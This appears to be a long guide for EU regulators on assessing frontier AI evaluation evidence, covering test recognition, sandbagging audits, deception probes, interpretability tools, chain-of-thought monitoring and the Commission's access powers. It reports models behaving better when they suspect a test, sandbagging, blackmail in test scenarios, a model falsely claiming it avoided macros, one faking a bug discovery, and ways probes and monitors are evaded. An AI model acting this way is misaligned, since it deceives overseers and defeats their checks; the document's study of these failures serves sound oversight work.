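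An earlier training checkpoint of Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned tests less often than the final model, and suppressing its recognition of tests affected its behaviour more. Suppressing some directions made it misbehave more than Claude Sonnet 4 in the main scenarios. Anthropic concludes that later training improved the model's behaviour in ways that didn't depend on recognising tests, but that this recognition probably accounted for some of the change.

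### What else the suppression might have changed

Any large change to a model's activations might make it behave worse, so Anthropic also subtracted ten random features at the same strength as the chosen ones. Misbehaviour stayed at zero, which suggests that a change of that size isn't enough by itself to cause it. The strengths matched less closely for the directions that came from pairs of texts, because those directions varied in size.

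A direction might also combine recognition with something else, such as attention to ethics. Anthropic considers this less likely because its pairs of texts didn't mention good or bad behaviour, but can't rule it out. A model might also use the "fake or suspicious content" feature to recognise a fraudulent email from a real customer, in which case removing the feature would make the model easier to fool in real use as well as in tests.

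Suppression may also have affected the model's reasoning. In one scenario, the altered model deleted incriminating files without first reasoning in writing, which is unusual when a model misbehaves on its own. Anthropic suggests that the change may have made the model take whatever actions were available, or reason less well. Poor reasoning explains the forbidden-data case less well, because the model described the policy correctly before breaking it.

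The researchers collected 1,000 ordinary responses from the earlier version to see whether recognising a test affected its behaviour without any interference. Even among responses that didn't mention a test, the recognition features predicted misbehaviour slightly better than chance. This supports the idea that unstated recognition affects behaviour, but the features explained only a small part of the variation.

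The 8–9% rate doesn't measure how often the model would fail in real use, because the scenarios were designed to tempt it, few users would create anything similar, and no user changes its activations. The experiment shows that the original score depended partly on the model recognizing the test, but it doesn't provide a corrected score.

The findings could arise without the model deliberately deceiving its testers. Anthropic suggests that recognising a test might remind the model of its ethical principles. This should still concern an official, because a model that needs that reminder won't get it during ordinary tasks.

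Others who looked at the results disagreed about how much the model's recognition that it was being tested had improved them. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo, which also tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that the model's low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Sonnet 4.5*, accepts that this awareness had some effect but doubts that it was the main cause. The model also improved in tests that it had no way of distinguishing from real use.

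### The same method in later models

Anthropic repeated the experiment for Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. In Opus 4.6, suppression modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly helping with misuse and obeying harmful system prompts, and had limited effects elsewhere. thezvi quotes these results in *Claude Opus 4.6*, along with two possible explanations from Anthropic. The model might be more willing to help with misuse in real conditions than in tests. Or checking whether a request is a test might be part of how the model spots misuse, in which case it would do the same with real requests and the original score would be about right.

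These explanations lead to different predictions, so testers could compare the model's behaviour on realistic requests that do and don't prompt it to mention a test. thezvi also complains that the question shouldn't be hard to test.

Suppression may not remove all of a model's recognition that it is being tested. According to thezvi, Anthropic found that suppression reduced how often Opus 4.6 mentioned tests but had less effect on unstated recognition. If so, the measured change in behaviour could be too small, although the side effects described above could make it too large.

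In 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations "appear largely able to distinguish evaluations from real usage", but that the effects on behaviour had so far been only modest. In terms of the calculation for Model A, the share of suspected tests differs greatly between evaluation and real use, but the failure rates with and without suspicion seem to differ much less.

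Some independent evidence supports the method. Researchers trained a model to write Python code in a distinctive style whenever it recognised an evaluation, so they knew how it should behave in real use. Changing its activations made it behave during a test as it did with real users. But this model had been given one known habit, and nobody knows in advance how a commercial model will behave when it doesn't recognise a test.

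### Sandbagging

Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms in an evaluation. A model that recognises a test might look safer by behaving better in a propensity test or by doing worse in a capability test. Suppose a developer applies stricter safeguards to any model that scores at least 60% on a biology test. A model that could score 75% but scores 50% would avoid them.

The UK's AI Security Institute has studied whether testers could catch a model behaving differently under test. In an exercise described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. A blue team then had to work out which ones, using outputs alone, the models' internals, or further training. Ten methods were tested, according to the Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*.

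The blue team couldn't reliably tell the sandbagging models from the honest ones. Methods based only on outputs failed when a model imitated a weaker one well. Probes showed more promise, but other behaviours the red team had trained into the models could mislead the probes.

Further training on the task, one of the usual elicitation methods, can bring out hidden ability. But a model that wasn't sandbagging may also improve with training, so a higher score afterwards doesn't prove sandbagging. This uncertainty matters less to a regulator, because if the model scores 75% after training, the developer should plan for 75% whether the earlier score reflected sandbagging or weak elicitation.

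The exercise shows that sandbagging would be hard to detect, but it isn't evidence that sandbagging is common, because the red team deliberately built the behaviour into its models. *White Box Control at UK AISI* reports that the Institute looked for obvious signs of sandbagging in its own past tests, across a wide variety of models and tasks, and found none. The Institute did find some cases of models recognising that they were being tested, and some "soft refusals", in which a model avoids a task without plainly declining it. Its search could have missed a model that sandbagged without obvious signs.

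### Whether better tests would solve the problem

A sceptic could argue that much of the alarm comes from counting remarks in the chain of thought. Models are trained on a lot of text about AI testing, so one that writes "this may be a test" could be repeating a familiar phrase that has no effect on its answer. Hsu and Arnesen's experiment and the study of models with published weights both support this view. The effect of editing reasoning in the Apollo study and the results of suppression in Claude are evidence against it. So far, the effect seems to depend on the model and the task, so a single result isn't enough to draw a conclusion about another model.

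A more practical objection is that many tests are unconvincing. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* tested open-weight models in scenarios where an AI agent could act against its employer, and most of the models almost never mentioned a test. Whether they recognized one depended on how plausible the task was, not on how realistic the surrounding details were. Removing instructions to reflect on their own thinking eliminated this recognition, even in capable models. Testers could easily reduce the problem by giving a model work that someone might want done.

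Such improvements may not last. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes several ways of testing models, and Infobae reports the company's warning that each generation notices artificial details more easily. A test that seems realistic to one model may therefore not seem realistic to the next. Even when OpenAI starts from real anonymised conversations, an inconsistency in a tool's simulated replies can reveal the test.

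Comparing tests with records of real use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, avoids some of this difficulty. It works for common situations, such as an agent that encounters a warning while writing code. But rare and catastrophic risks may have no real cases to compare, and there may be no records at all before release.

### Signs to look for in a report

Readers can't measure test recognition from a system card or Model Report, but some details help them judge how much it could have affected a score.

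- **The rate for each test.** Claude Sonnet 4.5's rates of 10% and 100% show why an overall average isn't enough. The rate in real use, if the developer has it, is just as important. If a model doesn't write a readable chain of thought, a rate of zero says almost nothing.
- **Results with and without stated recognition.** If a model failed in 1% of the runs that mentioned a test and 10% of the others, the average hides something important. The runs may involve different kinds of request, so the difference isn't proof that recognition caused it.
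- **A sudden fall in stated recognition.** The model may have stopped recognising tests, or training may have taught it not to mention them. An account of what the developer rewarded or penalised can help a reader tell which is more likely.
- **Improvement only in staged scenarios.** If misbehaviour falls sharply in artificial tests but not in realistic ones or in real use, the model may mainly have become better at recognising the artificial ones.
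- **Suppression experiments with controls.** A useful account gives behaviour before and after the change, the effect of random changes of the same size, and some check that the model could still do ordinary tasks. "Modest effects" could mean an increase from 0% to 2% or from 10% to 15%.
- **Capability scores that don't fit.** A new model that does worse than its predecessor on one dangerous subject while improving on related harmless ones needs an explanation. Soft refusals, a fault in the test and sandbagging could all produce this pattern.
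- **Missing results.** Anthropic withheld the full results of some tests of Claude Haiku 4.5, which involved scenarios such as blackmail, because the model so often recognised them that the company didn't trust the results. In 2026, an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment for the same reason. Both decisions were more honest than publishing a reassuring figure, but they left readers without the evidence that the tests were supposed to provide.

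## How to judge evidence from inside the model

A developer that expects doubts about its tests may add a line to its report such as "a probe found no sign of deception in Model A's activations". This finding depends on the examples chosen for training the probe and the threshold chosen for raising an alarm. Either choice can be a bad one, even though the finding can sound more objective than a refusal rate.

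How much outsiders can check depends on their access to the model. Tlaie and Farrell distinguish four levels. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs, and grey-box access adds a limited view of the internals, such as activations. De facto white-box access lets evaluators run any process on the model without copying its weights, and white-box access is unrestricted. A simple probe needs only the activations from one layer, so a developer could let outsiders check its claims about a probe without handing over the model.

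### Probes

To train a probe for deception, researchers collect some answers they know to be honest and some they know to be deceptive, and record the model's activations at one layer for each. They then fit a weight for each activation so that deceptive answers get high scores:

score = *w*₁*a*₁ + *w*₂*a*₂ + … + *b*

probability of deception = 1/(1 + e^−score).

With activations of 1.5 and 0.5, weights of 2 and −1, and *b* = −1, the score is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. Real probes use far more activations.

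If the probe also works on answers left out of its training, the activations contain something that distinguishes the two groups, which may not be deception. Researchers often get deceptive answers by instructing the model to lie, so a probe can succeed by detecting the instruction. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that its probes responded to the deceptive prompt, whether or not the model succeeded in deceiving. Such a probe could still indicate that a model has been told to deceive, but it can't show that a particular answer is deceptive.

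The same paper found that probes trained only on neutrally worded examples failed after trivial changes of style. Adding as few as four writing styles to the training examples made the probes work on styles they weren't trained on. A report should therefore describe a probe's training examples as well as its accuracy.

Different kinds of deception may also need different probes. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, measured how often a probe scores a random deceptive answer above a random honest one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. A single improved probe for all kinds of deception raised this figure by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind in hindsight raised it by 0.108. The instructions used to produce the training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. Natarajan and colleagues therefore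 advise organisations to decide which kinds of deception they fear and choose probes to match, but this is difficult if nobody knows what a model might do.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) presents a more optimistic view of a general detector. The researchers trained a probe that reads activations across all layers and positions, using what they describe as the most diverse set of falsehoods so far. They report that it detects deception effectively on unfamiliar kinds of input, including models lying about a hidden goal and long transcripts from a test of sabotage by AI agents. This is the right kind of test because regulators care about deception that the developer didn't think to include in the training examples.

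An official should ask for a control that tests whether the probe detects deception or only something that usually accompanies it. If every deceptive training example came from a prompt containing the word "secretly", the probe should also be tested on honest answers to prompts containing that word. The official should also ask for a comparison with a classifier that reads only the transcript, because if that classifier does as well as the probe, using the activations did not improve detection.

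A deception probe that detects nothing proves little by itself. The model may represent some kinds of deception differently from those in the probe's training examples, or at a layer the probe doesn't read.

### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers have to decide what a probe should look for. A sparse autoencoder instead learns a dictionary of features from a large collection of activations, and researchers work out afterwards what the features mean. It approximates each activation as a sum of a few directions from the dictionary:

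activation ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …,

where *d* is a feature's direction and *f* is how active the feature is. Training reduces the error in this approximation and typically penalises the total activity, so most features are inactive at any moment. For example, the activation (3, 4) could be 3 × (1, 0) + 4 × (0, 1), with a total activity of 7. If the dictionary also contains the direction (0.6, 0.8), one feature with an activity of 5 is enough, so training favours it.

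The features have no names, so a person or an AI model reads the texts on which a feature is most active and writes a label. That label may not fit the feature's activity on other texts. Suppose the 20 texts with the highest activity are all about bombs, so someone labels the feature "weapons". The feature may also be moderately active on thousands of other texts that list chemicals, including recipes for cleaning products. "The weapons feature was active" would then be poor evidence that Model A had recognised a weapon.

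Researchers can check a feature's label by collecting new texts with and without the named concept and counting how often the feature is active in each group. The texts without the concept should include some that resemble it, such as the cleaning recipes. Even a good label only establishes what the feature responds to, and the model may not use the feature to produce its answer. If no feature for deception is active, the dictionary may not contain one.

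### Interventions on activations

Researchers can find out whether an internal pattern affects behaviour by changing it and running the model again, as Anthropic did when it suppressed test recognition. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) used this method on two models with planted objectives, which were to promote a fictional dessert called Lunaria Mousse, to defend Ptolemy's theory of planetary motion, and to advocate for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. Each objective appeared on a particular group of prompts and not on matched control prompts.

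The researchers found features linked to each objective and suppressed them with increasing strength. The share of answers that expressed the objective fell from 100% to zero, and it stayed at zero on the control prompts. But when they suppressed the features only while the model was reading the prompt, nothing changed, even at four times the strength. Someone who had tried only this version might have concluded that the features had no effect, so a failed intervention doesn't show that a feature is uninvolved.

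A successful intervention shows that a pattern can affect the behaviour, though not that it normally does. Interventions can also create false evidence. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents tools for investigating 56 models with planted behaviours. One tool shifted a model's activations in a direction associated with honest answers. The altered models often produced false confessions of misalignment, and the agents wasted time investigating them.

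When researchers alter a model's internals to test what causes a behavior, the basic control is a random change of the same size. Researchers should also check that the altered model can still do ordinary tasks, because a model that no longer makes sense will usually also stop showing the behavior being studied, such as promoting mousse.

### Descriptions of activations in words

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Its answers are easy to read, but it can make things up like any other language model.

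Natural language autoencoders don't need a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to turn an activation into a short text and another copy to turn the text back into an activation. The better the reconstruction, the higher the reward. Their measure of success is

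1 − (reconstruction error / variance of the activations),

which is 0 for always guessing the average activation and 1 for a perfect reconstruction. The trained systems reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

This training rewards descriptions of the model's internals for accurate reconstruction, but doesn't directly reward them for being true. In one case, the text was about Korean historical records, and the description named a specific source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes were right more often than details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable. Researchers can check a claim about the input by reading the input, but they have no such check for a claim that the model suspects a test.

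The descriptions can still point researchers to something they can check. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any. The researchers suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the reply in its original language. These examples confirmed their suspicion, so they didn't have to rely on the descriptions for their conclusion.

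A description of a model's activations can sound revealing even if it contains nothing from them that wasn't already in the input. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested this on six kinds of factual question, such as which currency a country uses. They compared two activation-reading methods against the same language model given only the original text.

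| Model | LIT, which reads many activations | Patchscopes, which reads one activation | Original text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64% | 38% | 64% |
| Ministral 8B | 61% | 27% | 68% |

Neither method beat the text-only control on average. When the describing model knew facts that the target model didn't, it often presented its own knowledge as the target's. An official should therefore ask for the text-only control whenever a developer cites a verbal description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a model given the full input would probably do well on their accuracy tests too.

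The describing model, or oracle, can also miss the concept an auditor is looking for. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) used models with secret words to show that further training can give an oracle blind spots for particular concepts. An oracle's failure to report a secret is therefore weak evidence that there is none, unless the oracle has found similar secrets in other models. Reporting the oracle's confidence helps auditors set aside doubtful answers, but an oracle can still be confident and wrong, according to *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026).

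Changing a model's activations can provide stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, with a system prompt that indicated a reward for even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in text descriptions of its activations. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's activations at one token. Odd answers became more common than after a random change, and the model still always answered with a number. However, the effect was fragile. Small changes to the prompt altered the model's behaviour, and the experiment didn't appear to replicate on Anthropic's public API.

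### Words a model is ready to say

In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduces a way to list the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later. They call it the Jacobian lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations there affects the final layer, and averaged the results over 1,000 texts:

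*J* = average of (change at the final layer / change at this layer).

To read a new activation, the method multiplies it by *J* and applies the model's last step, which turns activations into a score for every token. The highest-scoring tokens form the readout. The averaging is meant to pick out words the model could use in many contexts.

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the readout before the model answered. When they replaced the lens's direction for "Soccer" with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers 88% of the time.

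Gurnee and colleagues also split the model's representation of each concept into the part the lens can express and the rest. The first part contained only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it worked 59% of the time, compared with 5% for a swap of the same size using the rest. This is a good control because it shows that the effect depends on the direction of the change as well as its size.

In safety audits, the readouts sometimes showed things before they appeared in the model's text. When Claude Opus 4.6 failed to find a bug in some software, it decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. The readout contained "panic" and "fake" before the model wrote any such word. In a blackmail test, removing words like "fake" and "fictional" from Sonnet 4.5's activations raised blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 out of 180, consistent with the earlier suppression experiments.

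A word in the readout doesn't prove an intention. When the researchers told a model to ignore a concept while copying unrelated text, the concept sometimes appeared in the readout, although it almost never did without the instruction. Just mentioning a concept could have almost as much effect as telling the model to concentrate on it. "Blackmail" might therefore appear only because the model is reading about an opportunity for blackmail. Testers could ask the model to summarise the same emails for a historian and see whether the word still appears.

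The absence of a word from the lens's readout proves even less about what information the model is using. In one test, a model correctly continued a passage in the past tense, but "past" never appeared in the readout. The word appeared only when the researchers asked when the events took place, although the model had used the information in both cases.

Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens reveals all strategic or misaligned reasoning, and they say a well-practised bad behaviour might bypass it. The lens also has trouble with concepts that take more than one token, and its readouts are mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the layers. We can't tell from a handful of audit cases how often words like "fake" appear in its readouts during harmless work.

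The title refers to a neuroscience theory in which a small set of information becomes available to many parts of the brain at once. The paper finds similar functions in language models but doesn't claim that the models reproduce the brain's whole architecture, and it takes no position on subjective experience. Hugging Face's *J-Space* likewise concludes that the results don't show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

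### The chain of thought

The chain of thought is the easiest of these kinds of evidence to collect, because it is already in words. But it can leave out what led to the answer. During training, Anthropic told Claude Mythos Preview to do a task without macros, which are shortcuts that run several commands at once. The model used one anyway and added a line to its program stating that it hadn't. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, descriptions of the model's activations suggested that the added line was meant to mislead the grader, but the model never wrote that.

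Testers can check whether a model's chain of thought omits something that affected its answer, even without access to the model's internals. They ask the same questions with and without a cue, such as a note that a professor favours answer B, and look for answers that change. If the cue changes 40 of 100 answers and the chain of thought mentions it in 10 of those, the omission rate is 75%. Testers also need to repeat the questions without the cue, because some answers will change by chance.

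A model mentioning a cue in its reasoning doesn't prove that the cue affected its answer. To test that, researchers can edit the reasoning and see whether the answer changes, as in the Apollo study of test recognition. If the answer stays the same whatever the reasoning contains, the reasoning is a poor guide to how the model reached the answer.

An incomplete chain of thought can still be useful for monitoring. A model planning a long act of sabotage may need to write down some of the steps, and a person or an AI monitor could notice them. Developers can measure how often a monitor catches misbehaviour by planting known cases in test runs. If a monitor catches 90 out of 100 cases for one model and 70 out of 100 for its successor, with the same rate of false alarms, the successor is harder to monitor.

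Martino Lena (2026) writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that OpenAI's September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra describes monitoring of the model's reasoning as harder and less reliable than before. OpenAI released the model anyway, treating its underlying alignment as the main safeguard, and said it wouldn't accept a further loss in its ability to monitor the reasoning. Evidence for alignment therefore matters more, but monitoring now provides weaker evidence of it. Measure 7.5 of the EU's Code of Practice gives a chain of thought that becomes harder for people to read as an example of a change to report to the AI Office.

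### The audit of a model with a hidden objective

Researchers can test how well auditing works by planting a secret in a model and asking others to find it. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), using a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how the model acquired its hidden objective.

First, the model trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed preferences of reward models, the AI models that score answers during training. Some were harmless, such as liking chocolate in recipes, and others were dangerous, such as disliking advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and conceal that it was doing so. Its hidden objective was to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including exploiting their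 errors.

Sheshadri and colleagues report that four human teams investigated the model without knowing its objective and that three found it. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that interpretability tools succeeded in the company's earlier experiments with this model by helping auditors trace its strange behaviour to the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe access to that data as crucial to those successes. An outside evaluator with the model's activations but not its training data would have a much harder job.

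People can't repeat the exercise once they know the answer, so later researchers used AI agents as auditors. The agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the documents about the Oxford study. The successful autoencoder may have worked mainly as a complicated way of searching for those documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained their tools only on general data. Without access to the model's training data, agents that could read verbal descriptions of activations found the objective in 12–15% of attempts. Agents without the descriptions succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. The descriptions sometimes named the fictional Oxford study.

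Agents that could search only the data from the first stage of training often looked up "reward model" and found the fictional study almost immediately. Descriptions of activations didn't help them. Agents that could also search the data from later training did worse, because they mostly searched that later data. Keyword search takes little effort and can work better than interpretability tools if a revealing document exists and the auditor knows roughly what to search for.

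A success rate of 15% also makes a clean audit weak evidence. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden objective and auditors never report one that isn't there. After a single audit that finds nothing, the chance that the model has one is

0.10 × 0.85/(0.10 × 0.85 + 0.90) = 8.6%,

which is only slightly below the original 10%.

### Newer comparisons of auditing tools

Testing tools on one planted objective can't show which of them work in general. Sheshadri and colleagues used 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and praising the work of Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally. They planted each behaviour in four versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a model with published weights, and trained all 56 models not to confess. An AI agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It submitted ten guesses per attempt and succeeded if any was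 right.

The most successful tools changed how the agent prompted the model and didn't use the model's internals. Text completion gives the model plain text to continue, without the usual chat format. User sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and prefilling forces it to start its answer with chosen words. Each tool worked much better when a second AI model generated many varied prompts for it.

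| Tools available to the agent | Uses internals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Chat and text completion with generated prompts | No | 58.0% |
| Chat and user sampling with generated prompts | No | 53.2% |
| Chat and prefilling with generated prompts | No | 51.6% |
| Chat and a change of activations towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders added little for any type of model in this comparison. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also found that the autoencoders didn't reliably help agents find the hidden objective. Tlaie and Farrell, by contrast, wrote in March 2025 that sparse autoencoders were probably among the most promising interpretability techniques.

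Tools that read a model's internals did help in some cases. In one group of models, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts using ordinary chat, and in 8 using a sparse autoencoder, because features about governance and regulation suggested what to ask. It found the bias in 14 attempts with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two of the prompting tools. For models that secretly faked results on impossible programming problems, the autoencoder picked out relevant features about programming tasks, but the agents asked general questions about puzzles and missed the behaviour.

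Results also depended on how the researchers planted and hid the behaviour. In the group of models that was easiest to investigate, tools that use internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. In models trained more strongly against confessing, the tools lowered it by 3 to 4 points. No one knows which of these models most resembles a commercial model with a real hidden objective. The auditing agent used Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, so a more capable auditor might make better use of the same tools.

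These results don't mean that officials can rely on ordinary conversations with a model. Many chat products don't let users remove the chat format or choose the first words of an answer, so evaluators may need special access even for methods that don't use the activations. Methods that used only outputs also sometimes failed in the UK's exercise on sandbagging. Internal tools are most useful for suggesting what to test next.

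### Internal evidence as a summary metric

A developer can easily turn internal evidence into a score, such as the share of answers that a deception probe flags. Suppose a probe flags 95% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones. If 1 answer in 1,000 is deceptive, then in 100,000 answers the probe flags 95 of the 100 deceptive ones and 999 of the 99,900 honest ones. Only 95 of the 1,094 flagged answers, or about 9%, are deceptive.

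In general, the share of alarms that are right is

*s* × *p*/(*s* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the share of answers that are deceptive, *s* is the share of those that the probe catches, and *f* is the share of honest answers that it flags. If the developer tested this probe on a collection in which half the answers were deceptive, 99% of its alarms would be right. Both percentages are correct, but the 99% would badly mislead an official who applied it to ordinary use.

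The probe would still be useful for choosing which answers to check, even though most of its alarms are false, as long as nobody treats an alarm as proof. At five minutes per answer, checking all 100,000 would take more than 8,000 hours, while checking only the 1,094 that set off alarms would take about 91 hours and find 95 of the 100 deceptive answers.

Using the alarms to estimate how often a model deceives people is harder. The probe flags 1.094% of answers, and the developer can correct this figure for known errors:

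estimated rate of deception = (share flagged − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

With *f* = 1%, this gives the correct rate of 0.1%. If the false alarm rate in real use is 1.1%, the probe flags 1.194% of answers, and the same correction gives 0.21%, about twice the true rate. Measuring a false alarm rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points would take about 38,000 answers confirmed to be honest.

An internal score can also depend on how much of a transcript the tool reads. To measure how often a model recognizes a test without saying so, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens per transcript and counted the transcript if any description mentioned a test. Anthropic reports rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions in coding, 26% for a standard programming benchmark, and less than 1% for real conversations held on its website. If each token had an independent 0.1%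 chance of a false mention, reading 50 tokens would wrongly flag 4.9% of transcripts, and reading 500 would wrongly flag 39%.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the 50-token rule arbitrary. They recommend using their measure to compare tests rather than to estimate how strongly a model believes it is being tested. On a blackmail test, their measure showed less recognition of the test than the model openly stated, because the sampled tokens often missed the relevant passage.

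Internal scores can also become training targets. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* cites research showing that models can easily evade probes. If a developer trains Model A until a probe stops flagging deception, the training may have removed either the deception or only the pattern that the probe detects. Evaluators therefore need at least one probe that was not used in the training, and they need to retest that probe on the new version of the model.

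## What to ask a developer for

An official who has read that Model A refuses 99% of harmful requests, and that a probe found no sign of deception, may still not know whether the model is safe to release. It makes more sense to start with requests that take the developer little work to answer than to ask for everything it has, which would be more material than anyone could read. The official can then use the answers to decide which requests that take more work are worth making.

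### Seven requests, in order

Each request answers a particular doubt about the score.

1. The conditions of the test. The official needs the exact version of the model, its settings and system prompt, the tools it had, the source of the requests and the grading rule. Without these, nobody can tell whether the 99% describes the model that people will use.
2. Transcripts. The official should see every failure and a random sample of the passes. The failures show how serious the harm was, and the passes show whether the grader missed any.
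3. Results with and without safeguards, on the same requests. A good score may depend on refusals or filters that an attacker can remove. The developer should also explain how hard it tried to bring out the model's full ability. Samwald and colleagues set a useful minimum in the EU's Code of Practice: testers must be at least as good at this as the people who might misuse the model.
4. Uncertainty. The 99% could be luck, or the best of ten results. The official needs the result for each question, an error margin that allows for related questions, and a list of every test the developer ran on the subject, including the ones it left out of the report.
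5. Evidence on test recognition. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test will get a misleading score. The developer should report how often the model mentioned a test, in each evaluation and in real use, and how it behaved when it did and when it didn't.
6. Internal evidence, with its controls. A probe may detect something other than deception, so the official needs its training examples, its false alarm rate and a comparison with a classifier that reads only the transcript. The developer should also disclose whether it trained the model against the probe. The Code already asks developers to describe the limitations of their safeguards, and its example is training on bad behaviour that makes later bad behaviour harder to identify.
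7. The findings that would overturn the conclusion. A condition like "if new risks emerge" lets the developer decide afterwards whether it has happened. "If an outside team gets instructions for a nerve agent past the filters" is something an official can check. The Code already requires developers to name such conditions.

A developer that follows the Code should already have transcripts, results with and without safeguards, and the data needed to calculate an error margin. Evidence about the model's internals and whether it recognizes tests may require new experiments, so officials should ask for it when a decision depends on it. Measuring how often a chatbot insults people, for example, probably doesn't require a probe.

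Officials can't easily tell whether a developer's list of tests is complete. The AI Office has launched a whistleblower tool, as Mätzler notes, and an employee could presumably use it to report a test the developer left out.

### How many transcripts to read

The Code requires at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer must add any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk. If the AI Office asks for more random samples, the developer must supply "a sufficiently large number".

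Five transcripts are enough to show what a test looked like, but not to check the grading. If the grader marked 2% of all transcripts wrongly, a random sample of five would have only about a 10% chance of including an error (1 − 0.98⁵), compared with 98% for a sample of 200. A report on 40 evaluations would contain 200 transcripts, but they can't replace a sample of 200 from one evaluation, because each evaluation may have its own grader. The AI Office should use its right to ask for more transcripts from the few evaluations that matter most to the decision.

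It also helps if the developer numbers all 1,000 transcripts and lets the official choose which ones to see, because this makes it harder for the developer to supply a flattering selection. An official worried about biological weapons can draw 50 transcripts from that category instead of hoping that a general sample includes enough.

### What evaluators get under the Code

Some doubts call for new tests rather than more documents. Under the Code, evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model. "As appropriate", this includes:

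- its chain of thought and its activations;
- its logits, which are the raw scores it gives to every possible next token;
- its gradients, which measure how much the output would change if an input or a weight changed slightly;
- the version with the fewest safeguards, such as a helpful-only model.

The teams should also get relevant training data, earlier test results, enough computing power and enough time. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods.

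Independent outside evaluators are entitled to the same, subject to one of the Code's security provisions. The developer may not store or analyse their inputs and outputs without permission, because it could then learn the questions and train its next model on them.

The words "as appropriate" are vague, and the developer initially decides what they mean. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) try to define them in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. They think the minimum is the model's outputs and reasoning text, a helpful-only version, and the ability to switch off the filters. They consider full access to activations and gradients to be beyond the current state of the art, so on their reading a developer could often comply without providing it.

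Developers have lagged behind even the simpler provisions. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had about a week with each of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In another evaluation, OpenAI assured METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. That assurance is useful, but an evaluator can't check it without seeing those results.

### What the European Commission can demand

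Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the Commission can test a model itself if the information the developer supplied isn't enough to judge whether the developer complies with the law. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from its panel of scientific experts. The Commission can appoint independent experts to do the testing, and a developer that fails to provide access risks a fine.

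*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) says that the access the European Commission may ask a developer for can include programming interfaces, internal access, source code, weights, the computers that host the model, and the ability to "inspect and modify the system state" while it runs. The last item would presumably cover reading and changing activations, though the regulation doesn't mention activations by name. The Commission may ask for everything the developer's own employees can use, and more. It sets the deadline, can specify a minimum connection speed, and can make the developer switch off any logging that would record what the testers do.

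These powers are strong on paper. Before they took effect in August 2026, the Commission depended on companies to cooperate voluntarily. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that OpenAI offered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic about its Mythos model had produced no comparable offer.

So far, the Commission appears to have used only its power to ask questions. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' break-ins, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Commissioner Virkkunen said the companies had reported incidents, but the Commission had learned of some from the press. The AI Office was still analysing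 the answers to its August requests, and she said investigations were possible.

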